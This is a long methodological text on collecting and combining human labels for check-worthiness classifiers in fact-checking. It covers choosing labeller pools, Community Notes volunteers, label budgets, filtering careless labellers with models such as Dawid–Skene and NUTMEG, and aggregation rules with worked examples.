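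A diverse pool won't automatically produce better labels. The research that Fazelpour and De-Arteaga review finds that diversity has mixed effects on how groups perform, ranging from positive to slightly negative. Diversity can improve discussion, because people in mixed groups are less likely to assume that everyone already knows what they know and feel less pressure to agree, but labellers who work alone don't get this benefit. Diverse groups can also draw on differences in what their members know, but tightly scripted tasks leave little room for this. The make-up of the pool should therefore matter most when labellers answer a descriptive question and least when they apply a detailed rule, although who writes the rule also matters.

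### People at risk and people who know the topic

Some would give priority to the people a claim could hurt, rather than giving everyone an equal say. One reason is fairness, since they are the ones who suffer if nobody checks the claim. Another is that they may notice things others miss. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga give the example of hate speech, where the targets of a slur may recognise it while the majority uses it without thinking. They connect this with standpoint theory, a school of feminist philosophy which holds that marginalised people sometimes understand social institutions better than those who benefit from them.

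The number of people who care about a claim can also be a poor guide to the harm it does. *Fact checking what matters* points out that some harms require thousands of believers, while others require only one. A consumer boycott hurts a large company only if many people join it. In 2016, thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story about abused children in the cellar of a Washington restaurant, and it took only one believer to attack the restaurant. Its staff would have been a negligible fraction of any representative pool of labellers.

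Deciding who is at risk is hard because a claim can affect people in different roles. Neumann and colleagues build on a theory of justice in information that separates a claim's sources, who spread it, from its subjects, whom it describes, and its seekers, who may rely on it. Each can be wronged in a different way. For example, a false claim that immigrants get free housing may expose immigrants, its subjects, to hostility, and it deceives other residents.

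The interests of speakers and readers can conflict within a single community. Neumann and colleagues describe how Facebook reportedly relaxed its standards after conservatives complained that its misinformation labels were biased. This helped conservative sources but left conservative readers more exposed to misinformation. A builder who asks "conservatives" which claims should be checked would need to know whether they are answering as speakers or as readers.

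Relying on people at risk has other problems. They may want every claim against their own group checked and take less interest in false claims by its members. They may also have to read abuse about themselves for hours, and Fazelpour and De-Arteaga warn of the toll on labellers' mental health. Belonging to a group doesn't guarantee the insight that standpoint theorists describe, which they say requires active engagement with the issues. One immigrant on a panel of ten also can't represent the range of views among immigrants.

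It is also unclear how often such a pool is necessary. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues assessed the possible harms from the 112 pieces of content in their study and found 10 outcomes that could affect members of a specific group, such as Jews, Muslims, police officers or trans people, and 39 that could affect much or all of society. However, all this content came from Full Fact's published checks, so it reflects what a national organisation had already thought worth checking. Claims that circulate within one small community would be the most likely to be missing.

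A knowledgeable pool is drawn from the group that knows most about a claim's topic, such as nurses for claims about hospital staffing. It often overlaps with the people at risk, but nurses are chosen here because they can tell an odd figure from a normal one, whether or not the claim could hurt them. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga give the example of Spanish text in which terms vary between countries, so each person is best placed to label their own dialect.

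The extra work of using a knowledgeable pool is mostly organisational, since each topic needs different labellers and someone has to match the claims to them. The approach typically fails when specialists confuse what interests them with what matters to everyone else. A nurse might dismiss an error as too obvious to check when most patients would believe it, or insist on correcting a technicality that would mislead nobody. The approach works best if the nurses answer a narrower question, such as whether a figure looks wrong or what a patient who believed it might do.

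An organisation can also assess harm directly. According to the International Fact-Checking Network, Full Fact's software can rank claims by likely harm, using a model that builds on Cunliffe-Jones's research.

### Volunteers on social media

Unlike the other pools, volunteers choose what to look at. Birdwatch, which Twitter launched as an American pilot in January 2021, let participants pick any tweet, say whether it was misleading and write a note explaining why. A builder could treat each tweet with a note as check-worthy and pay nothing for the labels. *A Survey on the Role of Crowds in Combating Online Misinformation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists large numbers and low cost as the main advantages of ordinary users over professionals.

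Saeed and colleagues compared the volunteers' choices with those of professional fact-checkers. By September 2021, 5,124 participants had written notes on 11,871 tweets. The researchers searched 76,769 professional fact-checks for the same claims and found matches for 2,208 of the tweets. Both groups wrote a lot about politics and health, and both turned to Afghanistan when the Taliban took over in August. In July, though, volunteers wrote more about health as the Delta variant of Covid-19 spread in the US, while professionals published fewer health checks, possibly because they had already checked the main claims about masks and vaccines.

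For most of the 2,208 tweets, professionals had checked the claim before the tweet appeared. Volunteers were therefore often responding to old falsehoods that a fact-checker might see no reason to check again. In 129 cases the volunteers responded first, on average about ten times as fast as the professionals.

The researchers conclude that the crowd mostly matches the experts' choice of topics, which is much weaker than agreeing on which claims to check. About 81 per cent of the tweets with notes had no match among the professional checks, although the matching process will have missed some. One volunteer wrote notes on 656 tweets, 643 of which nobody else had annotated, and about 71 per cent of the 656 concerned US politics. If a model builder had used every tweet with a note as a positive example, more than 5 per cent of the positives would have reflected this one person's interests.

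Twitter's Birdwatch is now X's Community Notes, where a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Around 10 per cent of X's notes pass this test, according to Mündges (2026) in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. A post therefore carries a visible note only if somebody noticed it, wrote a convincing note and won over people from the other side. A note on a false claim that splits the parties may fail at the last step because the claim is contentious. The lack of a note is therefore very weak evidence that a post did not deserve a check.

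Mündges also points out that each copy of a post needs its own note, while Meta's software can attach a professional fact-check to every copy it finds. A dataset built from notes would therefore have the same problem with repeated claims as one built from annotated debate transcripts.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has replaced its professional fact-checking programme in the US with volunteer-written Community Notes, and in September 2026 it announced tests of the notes in 16 Latin American countries. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the company's oversight board wants it to keep both. Meta says its US notes now cover twice as many posts a day as the old programme did. But for *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026), Mantzarlis looked up Instagram posts that the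 news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found notes on only 3.0 per cent of them. On X the figure was 20.5 per cent. Both Meta's figure and his can be right if the volunteers mostly write about posts that AFP did not check.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes from the month before the US midterm elections. About a quarter concerned US politics, and many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary context without checking a fact. A builder would have to remove these before using the notes as evidence of check-worthiness. Some notes did correct false posts by politicians. Meta used to forbid its professional partners from flagging such posts, so labels from the old programme would have missed them even if the professionals thought they were worth checking.

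*Fact-check?* (2026) found that, among posts users wanted someone to verify, about a fifth of those on politics, crime or health received a note, compared with about one in nine on sports or the economy. Inaccurate posts received notes more often than accurate ones in every topic, so a positive label partly means that the post was wrong. *Request a Note* (2025), a study of formal requests for notes on X, found that requested posts about politics or science were less likely to receive one and those about entertainment or finance more likely. The results for politics are opposite, but both may be right because the studies started from different sets of posts. Neither supports a general rule about which topics volunteers prefer. *Request a Note* also found that requested posts by Republicans were more likely to receive notes than those by Democrats. This alone doesn't prove bias, because posts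 that seemed more misleading also received more notes.

Volunteers seem to choose posts from larger accounts than expert fact-checkers do, according to research cited in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). Their choices also depend partly on professionals, since about one note in twenty cites a fact-checking source, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). AI now makes many of the choices. Mündges cites a finding that eight AI contributors wrote just over half of all visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026.

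Supporters of crowdsourcing often cite experiments in which a small, politically balanced crowd did as well as professionals. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes these experiments as tests of how people judge contested political news. They are good evidence that ordinary people can assess a story they are given, but they don't show that volunteers will find the stories that most need assessing. The paper also warns that if notes cover some communities well and others barely at all, unlabelled posts in the neglected communities can look verified. A classifier trained on those notes would learn to overlook the same communities.

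### Matching the pool to the purpose

No pool is right for every classifier, but for most purposes one is easier to defend than the rest.

| Purpose of the classifier | Defensible pool | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sort claims for one fact-checking organisation | its own fact-checkers | collect new labels when its audience or priorities change |
| Find every checkable claim and leave importance to editors | trained students or researchers | write a detailed rule and adjudicate disagreements |
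| Try out a question before paying for the full dataset | paid crowd workers | don't present the results as public opinion |
| Estimate what the public wants checked | representative pool | name the population and sample it at random |
| Give each community's concerns the same weight | stratified pool | fix and publish the groups before labelling starts |
| Warn of claims that could hurt a particular group | people at risk | recruit enough of them to show their disagreements, and limit their exposure to abuse |
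| Spot suspicious claims in a technical field | knowledgeable pool | let others judge how much the public would care |
| Predict which posts will receive a community note | platform volunteers | don't treat posts without notes as unworthy of a check |

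## How many labels to collect, and which to discard

Once the town newspaper has chosen residents as its labeller pool, it has to decide how many should read each claim. A soft label from a handful of people can be far from the whole pool's opinion, as any small poll can. More labels reduce the error, but the money could instead buy labels for new claims. Some labels also come from people who didn't read the claim, and the usual ways of removing those labels can also remove those of honest dissenters.

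### The sampling error of a soft label

Let p be the share of the pool who would say yes to a claim, and count each yes as 1 and each no as 0. The answer of one randomly chosen labeller then averages p, and its variance (the average squared distance from p) is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

If m labellers answer independently, their variances add up, so the number of yeses has variance m × p(1 − p). Dividing that number by m gives the soft label and divides the variance by m². The square root is the typical size of the error:

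standard deviation of the soft label = √(p(1 − p)/m)

The table applies this to a claim that 60 per cent of the pool want checked. It also shows the probability that the majority vote is no, and the probability (0.75 to the power of m) that none of the claim's m labellers belong to a group that makes up 25 per cent of the pool.

| Labellers per claim | Standard deviation | Majority says no | Group absent |
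|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 35% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 32% | 24% |
| 11 | 0.15 | 25% | 4% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 15% | under 0.1% |

Halving the error in a soft label takes four times as many labels. If 60% of labellers would call a claim check-worthy, the soft label from five of them equals 0.6 only about a third of the time. Claims on which nearly everyone agrees need far fewer labels for the same precision. If 95% would call a claim check-worthy, the soft label from five labellers already has a standard deviation of 0.10.

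When nobody from a group labels a claim, the label shifts as well as becoming noisier. Suppose 90 per cent of the group and 50 per cent of everyone else want the claim checked, which again makes 60 per cent overall. Without the group, the label estimates 0.5 instead of 0.6. The newspaper can prevent this by reserving one in four labelling places for the group.

The formula covers one claim at a time. If different people label each claim, their individual habits tend to cancel out over the dataset, but if the same five people label everything, a generous labeller raises every target. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated tests of AI models with and without these habits among the raters. Including them raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, and from 9 to 20 on a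 set of comments rated for toxicity.

### More claims or more labels per claim

With a budget of B labels, a builder can label n claims m times each, where n × m = B. Some simple algebra shows why more claims often win. Suppose the newspaper only wants the average share of yeses over all the claims in town. Let V be the variance of p from claim to claim, and W the average of p(1 − p). The variance of the estimate is

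V/n + W/(nm) = (mV + W)/B

For a fixed budget, W/B stays the same while mV/B grows with every extra label per claim, so one label per claim is best. If V is 0.0625 and W is 0.1875, then 5,000 labels give a standard deviation of 0.007 with one label per claim and 0.010 with five. But every claim looks unanimous when it has only one label, so a builder who wants to know which claims divide people has to pay for several labels per claim.

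#### Budgets for training

In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) worked out how much extra labels help a simple classifier when all labellers follow the same underlying rule, with random noise. If the builder keeps every label and the model has the right form, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√(nm), where n is the number of claims and m is the number of labels per claim. A thousand claims with 16 labels each then give about the same error as 16,000 claims with one label each. If the builder keeps only majority votes, the benefit of extra labels grows with √m instead of m, so the same thousand claims are equivalent to about 4,000 with one label each.

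Majority votes do better when the model has the wrong form. They keep the √m benefit, while the method that uses every label gains almost nothing from repeated labels on the same claim. Spreading a fixed budget over more claims does no worse in any of these cases. The theory leaves out the cost of finding claims, which is small for political speech, and doesn't account for groups with different opinions.

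Experiments with wrong labels give more mixed results. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled errors to the labels of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples mattered more as errors became more common. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, review earlier work in which repeat labels worked better for some decision trees with very noisy labels, but labelling new examples worked better for adapting language models with labels that had realistic errors. The second case is closer to a modern check-worthiness classifier.

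*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) measured how many labels per item a model needs when it trains on soft labels. It used 3,113 pairs of sentences, and 100 people had judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other. Kohli trained models on random subsets of those answers and compared them with a model trained on all 100. The table shows how much of the full improvement over majority-vote training each subset achieved on two measures: how closely the model's output matched the spread of human answers, and whether the model was least certain about the pairs that divided people most.

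| Labels per item | Matching the spread of answers | Identifying divisive items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A smaller experiment on 990 chatbot conversations rated for safety showed a similar pattern, with 90 and 62 per cent at three labels. These figures slightly overstate how well small budgets perform, because Kohli used all 100 labels per item to decide when to stop training. Kohli also kept the number of items fixed, so the experiment shows what extra labels add but not whether new items would have added more. Kohli calls the best split between items and labels per item an open question.

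A builder can save money by collecting extra labels only for the claims that need them. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, suggest assigning more labellers to items likely to cause disagreement, and tested whether models could predict that disagreement from the text. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was at best 0.31 for toxicity, 0.39 for offensiveness and 0.45 for hate speech. The models often underestimated disagreement on items that split people into opposing camps, which most need extra labels.

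If the newspaper stops collecting labels when the first three labellers agree, it may record a divisive claim as unanimous. When 60 per cent of the pool would say yes, all three will give the same answer 28 per cent of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³).

Other ways of saving labels depend on there being one right answer. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) simulated ten labellers who were right 80 to 100 per cent of the time. A method that used their known accuracy needed 2.75 labels per example, compared with 4.78 for the next most efficient method, so 15,000 labels would cover about 5,450 examples instead of 3,140. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) predicted which answers would disagree with the majority and cancelled those assignments before anyone did them. On two image datasets this saved over 35 per cent of repeat labels and preserved more than 99.9 per cent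 of majority votes. The method would be unsuitable for questions of opinion, because it saves labels by not asking the people it expects to disagree.

#### Budgets for testing

Dorner and Hardt proved that a builder with a large enough budget should collect one label per item when testing which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate. They define the correct answer as the one most of the labeller population would give. If each labeller gives that answer 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three gives it 89.6 per cent of the time, which makes the measured gap between the classifiers 1.32 times as large as it would be with one label per item. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items instead reduces the noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which helps the comparison more.

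The theorem can fail if labelling errors systematically favour the worse classifier, if majority voting improves the labels mainly where it helps the better classifier, or if new items are expensive. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) gives the same advice based on experiments. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings for half as many documents.

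Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that the number of labels to collect depends on how the builder scores the models. Using patterns of disagreement from real datasets, they simulated two models, one of which matched people's answers better, and looked for the smallest number of labels that could reliably tell them apart. With toxicity data, comparing majority votes took 2,500 labels and worked best with one label per item, while comparing the full spread of answers took 1,000 labels and worked best with 120 per item.

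In a blog post about this research, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that builders often need more than ten. That is reasonable advice for measuring disagreement, but with 1,000 labels in total, collecting 120 per item would cover only eight comments, far too few to represent what people post online. When Pandita and colleagues instead looked for the narrowest confidence interval, with the same total and the same score, five labels per item worked best. Their simulated models also gave as many answers per item as the people did, whereas a check-worthiness classifier gives one score.

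Some scores rank a worse model above a better one when labels are few. Suppose 60 per cent of people want a claim checked, and two models are tested against a single label. One model gives the correct 0.6 and the other gives 1. The average absolute distance from the label is 0.48 for the correct model and 0.40 for the other, so the wrong model scores better. With squared distance, the averages are 0.24 and 0.40, so the correct model scores better. Squared distance therefore allows a fair comparison with one label per claim, while absolute distance requires many.

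With 10,000 labels, the newspaper might reasonably collect five for each of 1,500 training claims, one for each of 1,000 test claims used to compare models, and 25 for each of 60 test claims used to check whether the model recognises claims that divide the town. The exact numbers are a judgement call, but training and testing don't need the same number of labels per claim.

### Careless labellers and attention checks

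Collecting more labels won't remove the effect of careless answers. If a tenth of labellers click at random, a claim that 90 per cent of careful people want checked gets an average soft label of 0.86 instead of 0.9. If that tenth always click no, the average is 0.81.

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it can answer, such as an instruction to choose no. In a yes-or-no task, someone clicking at random passes each check half the time, so one check is weak evidence of attention. Careful people also make occasional mistakes. Suppose the newspaper uses eight checks and allows one mistake. A random clicker has a 3.5 per cent chance (9/256) of passing, while a careful person who gets each check wrong 5 per cent of the time has a 94 per cent chance. Half the checks should have yes as the right answer, or somebody who always clicks no could pass them all.

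Even these checks wrongly flag some careful labellers. If 15 of 100 labellers click at random, about 14 of them will fail, along with about 5 of the 85 careful ones. Roughly a quarter of those who fail would therefore be careful labellers.

A check also has to test only whether labellers read the sentences. ClaimBuster's hidden test sentences would fail this standard because they also tested people's views on importance.

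### How the Dawid–Skene model works

Many datasets have no attention checks, and builders often judge labellers by their answers alone. Most methods for doing this descend from a model that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979 to deal with errors in clinical records. It assumes that each item has one true answer and that each labeller has their own error rates. Nobody knows the answers or the error rates at the start, so the method estimates each from the other:

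1. For each claim, take the share of labellers who said yes as the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Using those probabilities, estimate how often each labeller says yes when the true answer is yes, and how often when it is no.
3. Using those rates, recalculate the probability for each claim, so that answers from more reliable labellers count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

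This works well for a prescriptive question, where a labeller who often disagrees with the others is probably misapplying the rule. For a descriptive question, it can fail badly. Suppose five residents, one of them an immigrant, carefully label the same 100 claims. All five say yes to 40 claims and no to another 40. The other 20 concern immigrants, and only the immigrant wants them checked.

Step 1 gives those 20 claims a probability of 0.2. The expected number of true yeses is therefore 40 + 20 × 0.2 = 44, and the expected number of true noes is 56. In step 2, the immigrant appears to say yes to 16 of the 56 true noes, or 29 per cent, while the other four never do. The other four appear to miss 4 of the 44 true yeses, or 9 per cent. Step 3 then compares the two possible answers for each of the 20 claims:

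- true answer yes: 0.44 × 0.09⁴ × 1 ≈ 0.00003
- true answer no: 0.56 × 1⁴ × 0.29 ≈ 0.16

The probability of yes is 0.00003 ÷ (0.00003 + 0.16), or about 0.0002, so one round has reduced the soft label from 0.2 to almost zero. Once the estimates converge, the immigrant appears to answer yes wrongly to a third of the claims whose true answer is no. That person's yes then counts for less on every other claim, including those about roads or schools. Consistent disagreement makes this worse because it gives the model more evidence of apparent error.

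### What spam filters remove

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether such methods remove careless people or people with unusual opinions. They needed datasets that still contained answers from known spammers, people whom the original researchers had excluded for poor-quality work. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people, 19 of them known spammers, each rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety. In the other, 207 crowd workers, 40 of them known spammers, answered 16 questions about their working lives.

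The researchers ranked the labellers separately on three measures and removed the lowest-ranked first. MACE, a relative of the Dawid–Skene model, assumes that a labeller either gives the one true answer or follows a personal habit, such as always clicking no. CrowdTruth measures agreement with other labellers but makes allowances for ambiguous items. The third measure was a labeller's average agreement with each of the others, corrected for chance.

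On the crowd workers' survey, MACE, CrowdTruth and average agreement never classified people more accurately than removing nobody, which is right for about 81 per cent of them. On the safety ratings, MACE and average agreement did slightly better than removing nobody, but only when they removed fewer than 10 per cent of people, and they did best at 2 to 4 per cent. Under every method, removing more people eventually moved the average answers away from those of the genuine labellers. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers fastest. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5 per cent of labellers on the basis of their answers, although 15 to 19 per cent of the people in these datasets were known spammers.

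The filters failed largely because most spammers' answers looked like everybody else's. The few who stood out were less random than honest labellers, often giving nearly the same answer every time. All three methods easily found artificial spammers added to the data who clicked at random. When the artificial spammers always gave the most common answer, MACE found them all in the safety data, but the other two methods struggled, and all three failed on the survey.

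This is a serious problem for check-worthiness, where "no" is usually the most common answer. In the ClaimBuster data with 24 per cent positives, a person who clicked "no" on every sentence would match the final label 76 per cent of the time. A careful labeller with unusual priorities could easily score lower, and a filter based on agreement would then remove the careful labeller before the person who always clicked "no".

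Two datasets are weak evidence for an exact limit such as 5 per cent. Earlier researchers had identified the known spammers partly from their answers, so some may have been honest. Neither problem makes it safer to judge carelessness by disagreement.

### NUTMEG: a different true answer for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) changes MACE's central assumption by giving each item one true answer per group of labellers. It assumes that labellers give their own group's answer when they are trying and otherwise answer from personal habit. The model estimates each group's answers and each labeller's competence, which is the probability that they are trying. In the example of the 100 claims, it could record yes for immigrants and no for the other residents without lowering anyone's estimated competence, provided there were enough immigrant labellers for it to detect the pattern.

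The researchers tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. They created 150 labellers, with 80 per cent in a majority and 20 per cent in a minority, and gave each of 500 items five labels. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often labellers answered at random. As disagreement between the groups increased, majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two similar methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of labellers' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

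Recovering a small group's answers still takes many labels per item. In another simulation, five labels per item were enough to recover 92 per cent of the answers from a group that made up 30 per cent of labellers, but a group of 10 per cent would have needed more than 15. Recruiting more people from the small group would be cheaper than buying more labels from everyone.

The simulations favoured NUTMEG because they followed its assumption that everyone in a group shares the same opinion. On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's ratings of politeness better than models trained on majority votes, MACE labels or every individual answer. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues suggest that the groups they used didn't explain disagreement about offensiveness.

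NUTMEG also repeats the Dawid–Skene problem inside each group. In the passport example, 80 per cent of immigrants and 20 per cent of other residents wanted the claim checked. NUTMEG is meant to recover a yes for immigrants and a no for everyone else. The dissenting fifth of each group would look careless if they regularly differed from their own group, and the output would not preserve the proportions of 0.8 and 0.2.

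| Method | What the builder must know in advance | Effect on a consistent minority |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | the right answers to the checks | none, if the checks involve no opinion |
| Dawid–Skene or MACE | that each claim has one true answer | makes its members look unreliable |
| NUTMEG | which group each labeller belongs to, and that the group largely agrees | protects it only if it is one of the named groups |

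### Filtering for diligence without filtering for opinion

For a descriptive question, the newspaper should judge whether people did the work without looking at whether they agreed with anyone. Fleisig and colleagues recommend combining labelling behaviour with other evidence, such as test questions with known answers and the time people spend on the task. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Write the rules for removal before collecting any labels, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing who said what.
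2. After eight of the claims, ask a yes-or-no question about the text itself, such as whether the claim mentions the swimming pool. Make yes the right answer to four of them, and flag anyone who gets more than one wrong.
3. Record how long each answer takes. Flag people who repeatedly answer faster than anyone could read the claim, using a limit from a trial in which staff read as fast as they can.
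4. Show ten claims twice, far apart, and flag people whose answers change on about half of them, as they would for someone clicking at random. Allow a few changes, since honest people waver over borderline claims.
5. Treat a long run of identical answers as a reason to look at the other evidence, never as a reason for removal. A resident who thinks only one claim in twenty deserves a check has a 36 per cent chance of saying no to any 20 claims in a row.
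6. Remove a person only if they fail the reading questions and at least one of the tests in steps 3 and 4. Remove all their labels, because keeping only the plausible ones would bring agreement back in as a test.
7. Compare the removal rate across groups. If the rules remove far more people from one group, check whether the reading questions were really testing fluency in English, and correct them before removing anyone.
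8. Replace each person removed with someone from the same group, so that the filter doesn't change the make-up of the pool.

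## Turning several yes-or-no labels into one training target

The newspaper now has several residents' answers for each claim, but most classifiers learn from one target per claim, so the answers have to be combined. For a question of opinion, the best default is the plain average, which keeps all the information that a model with a single score could use. Majority vote is the usual choice, but it trains the model to be more certain than the labellers were.

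### Five rules and what they produce

Count each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and call the m answers to a claim y₁ to yₘ. Five rules cover most practice:

- The mean is the share who said yes, ȳ = (y₁ + … + yₘ)/m. This is the soft label.
- Majority vote gives 1 if more than half said yes and 0 otherwise.
- Unanimity gives 1 only if everybody said yes.
- Any-yes gives 1 if at least one person said yes.
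- The weighted mean is Σwⱼyⱼ ÷ Σwⱼ, where the builder chooses a weight wⱼ for each labeller.

The nine organisations that checked the 2016 US election debates can be treated as labellers. *It Takes Nine to Smell a Rat* (Vasileva, Atanasova and colleagues, 2019) includes an excerpt showing which of them checked each sentence. The table applies the rules to five of those sentences and counts a published check as a yes. In the weighted mean, PolitiFact and FactCheck.org, which specialise in checking facts, each count three times as much as any other organisation.

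| Sentence | Who checked it | Mean | Weighted mean | Majority | Unanimity | Any-yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton: Trump's tax plan would lose 3.5 million jobs | ABC, Chicago Tribune, FactCheck.org, New York Times, NPR, PolitiFact | 0.67 | 0.77 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinton: Trump thinks climate change is a Chinese hoax | ABC, Chicago Tribune, CNN, FactCheck.org, Guardian, Washington Post | 0.67 | 0.62 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
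| Trump: "I did not" | ABC, Chicago Tribune, NPR, PolitiFact, Washington Post | 0.56 | 0.54 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinton: her own plans would bring 10 million jobs | Chicago Tribune | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinton: "Take clean energy" | nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An organisation that did not check a sentence has not really answered no, so the table shows only how the rules behave. Of the 5,415 sentences in all four debates, any-yes makes 880 positive (16 per cent), majority vote makes 57 positive (1 per cent) and unanimity makes one positive. Majority vote keeps less than a third of the number that the average organisation checked (about 186), because the organisations often chose different sentences.

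The any-yes rule suits a builder who mainly wants to avoid missing claims, but its meaning changes with the number of labellers. A claim that 5 per cent of residents want checked has a 23 per cent chance of getting at least one yes from five labellers and a 72 per cent chance from 25. One careless click is also enough to make the final label a yes. Unanimity has the opposite weakness, since a claim that 95 per cent want checked gets a yes from all 25 labellers only 28 per cent of the time.

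### Choosing weights

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats combining labels as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. It distinguishes between recovering a true answer from people who make mistakes and combining views that are all legitimate. This matches the difference between prescriptive and descriptive questions, and the two require weighting the labels differently.

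If there is a true answer, more accurate labellers should get more weight. When yes and no are equally common, the best weight for a labeller who is right with probability a is ln(a/(1 − a)). This gives 2.2 for a labeller who is right 90 per cent of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 60 per cent of the time, so one 90 per cent labeller outvotes five 60 per cent labellers.

If all labellers are equally accurate, the weights are equal and the rule becomes majority vote. But majority vote can go wrong when positives are rare. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) proved that it matches the best possible guess on every item only if the labellers' error rate is lower than the share of the rarer category. This assumes that labellers are as likely to mistake a yes for a no as a no for a yes.

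Suppose labellers err 10 per cent of the time, and two out of three call a sentence check-worthy. One yes cancels the no, and the remaining yes multiplies the odds that the sentence is check-worthy by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If 24 per cent of sentences are check-worthy, as in the ClaimBuster data, the odds rise from 0.24/0.76 to 2.8, a probability of 74 per cent. If only 3 per cent are, as in the 2018 CheckThat! data, the odds rise from 0.03/0.97 to 0.28, a probability of 22 per cent, so majority vote would label the sentence check-worthy when it probably isn't.

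For questions of opinion, where annotators have no error rate, weights can instead correct the make-up of the pool. Suppose five immigrants and five other residents judge the passport claim, and four of the immigrants and one of the others say yes. The plain mean is 0.5. Giving the immigrants' answers a combined weight of 0.1, their share of the town, and the others' answers 0.9 gives 0.26, the mean that a representative pool would produce.

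A builder could also give more weight to labels from people a claim might hurt. That would break anonymity, the principle in voting theory that a rule should ignore who cast each vote. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is always desirable for AI systems, since some people have more at stake than others. They would have the weights chosen democratically, which is sensible because whoever sets the weights can determine the result.

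### Why averaging loses nothing

If a model gives each claim a single score, training it on the average of five answers is the same as training it on each answer separately, provided every claim has the same number of labels.

Most classifiers train by minimising log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the answer that occurred. For a score s and an answer y, it is

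ℓ(y, s) = −y ln s − (1 − y) ln(1 − s)

A yes therefore costs −ln s, and a no costs −ln(1 − s). The score is the same for all m answers to a claim, so averaging the penalty over them only averages the y's:

(1/m) Σ ℓ(yⱼ, s) = −ȳ ln s − (1 − ȳ) ln(1 − s) = ℓ(ȳ, s)

The right-hand side is the log loss on the mean. Since the two quantities are equal for every possible score, they push the model in the same direction at every step of training. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best score:

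−ȳ/s + (1 − ȳ)/(1 − s) = 0, so s = ȳ

With three yeses and two noes, a score of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.67 and a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.98. No model can get a loss below 0.67 on these labels. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, explain this by splitting the loss into a fixed part, which measures how much the labellers disagree, and a part that measures how far the model is from their answers. A high loss on divisive claims therefore doesn't prove that the model is bad.

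Squared error, another common penalty, has the same best score. Write yⱼ − s as (yⱼ − ȳ) + (ȳ − s) and expand the square. The cross terms add up to zero, which leaves

(1/m) Σ (yⱼ − s)² = (ȳ − s)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The last term does not depend on the score, so separate answers and their mean again lead to s = ȳ.

Absolute error, which can favour the wrong model in a test with few labels, is also unsuitable for training. It is lowest at a score of 1 whenever ȳ is above 0.5, so the model would learn the majority's answer even if it were trained on every vote.

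The mean discards who gave each answer. A labeller-specific model needs this information because it predicts each person's or group's answer, so the newspaper should keep each labeller's answers on file. It can calculate any of the five targets from them later, but it can't recover the separate answers from a majority vote.

*To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) compares keeping noisy labels separate with aggregating them, and favours separation when errors are common or labellers are few. By "aggregating", the paper means reducing the answers to a single category, by majority vote or a method like Dawid–Skene. Its loss for separate labels is the average over each item's labels, so with log loss, as the proof shows, keeping them separate is the same as training on their mean.

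Their reasoning is easy to see with three labellers. If each errs 20 per cent of the time, a majority vote errs 10 per cent of the time. If each errs 40 per cent of the time, the majority still errs 35 per cent of the time, so the builder has replaced three separate pieces of evidence with one that is barely more reliable. The general result compares worst-case limits on the error, so it doesn't show which method will do better on a given dataset.

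### When claims have different numbers of labels

If claim i has mᵢ labels, the total loss over separate answers is

Σ mᵢ × ℓ(ȳᵢ, sᵢ)

If the builder trains on each label separately, a claim with 14 labels counts seven times as much as a claim with two, whereas the two claims count equally if the builder trains on one mean per claim. To make the two methods match, the builder has to weight each mean by its number of labels.

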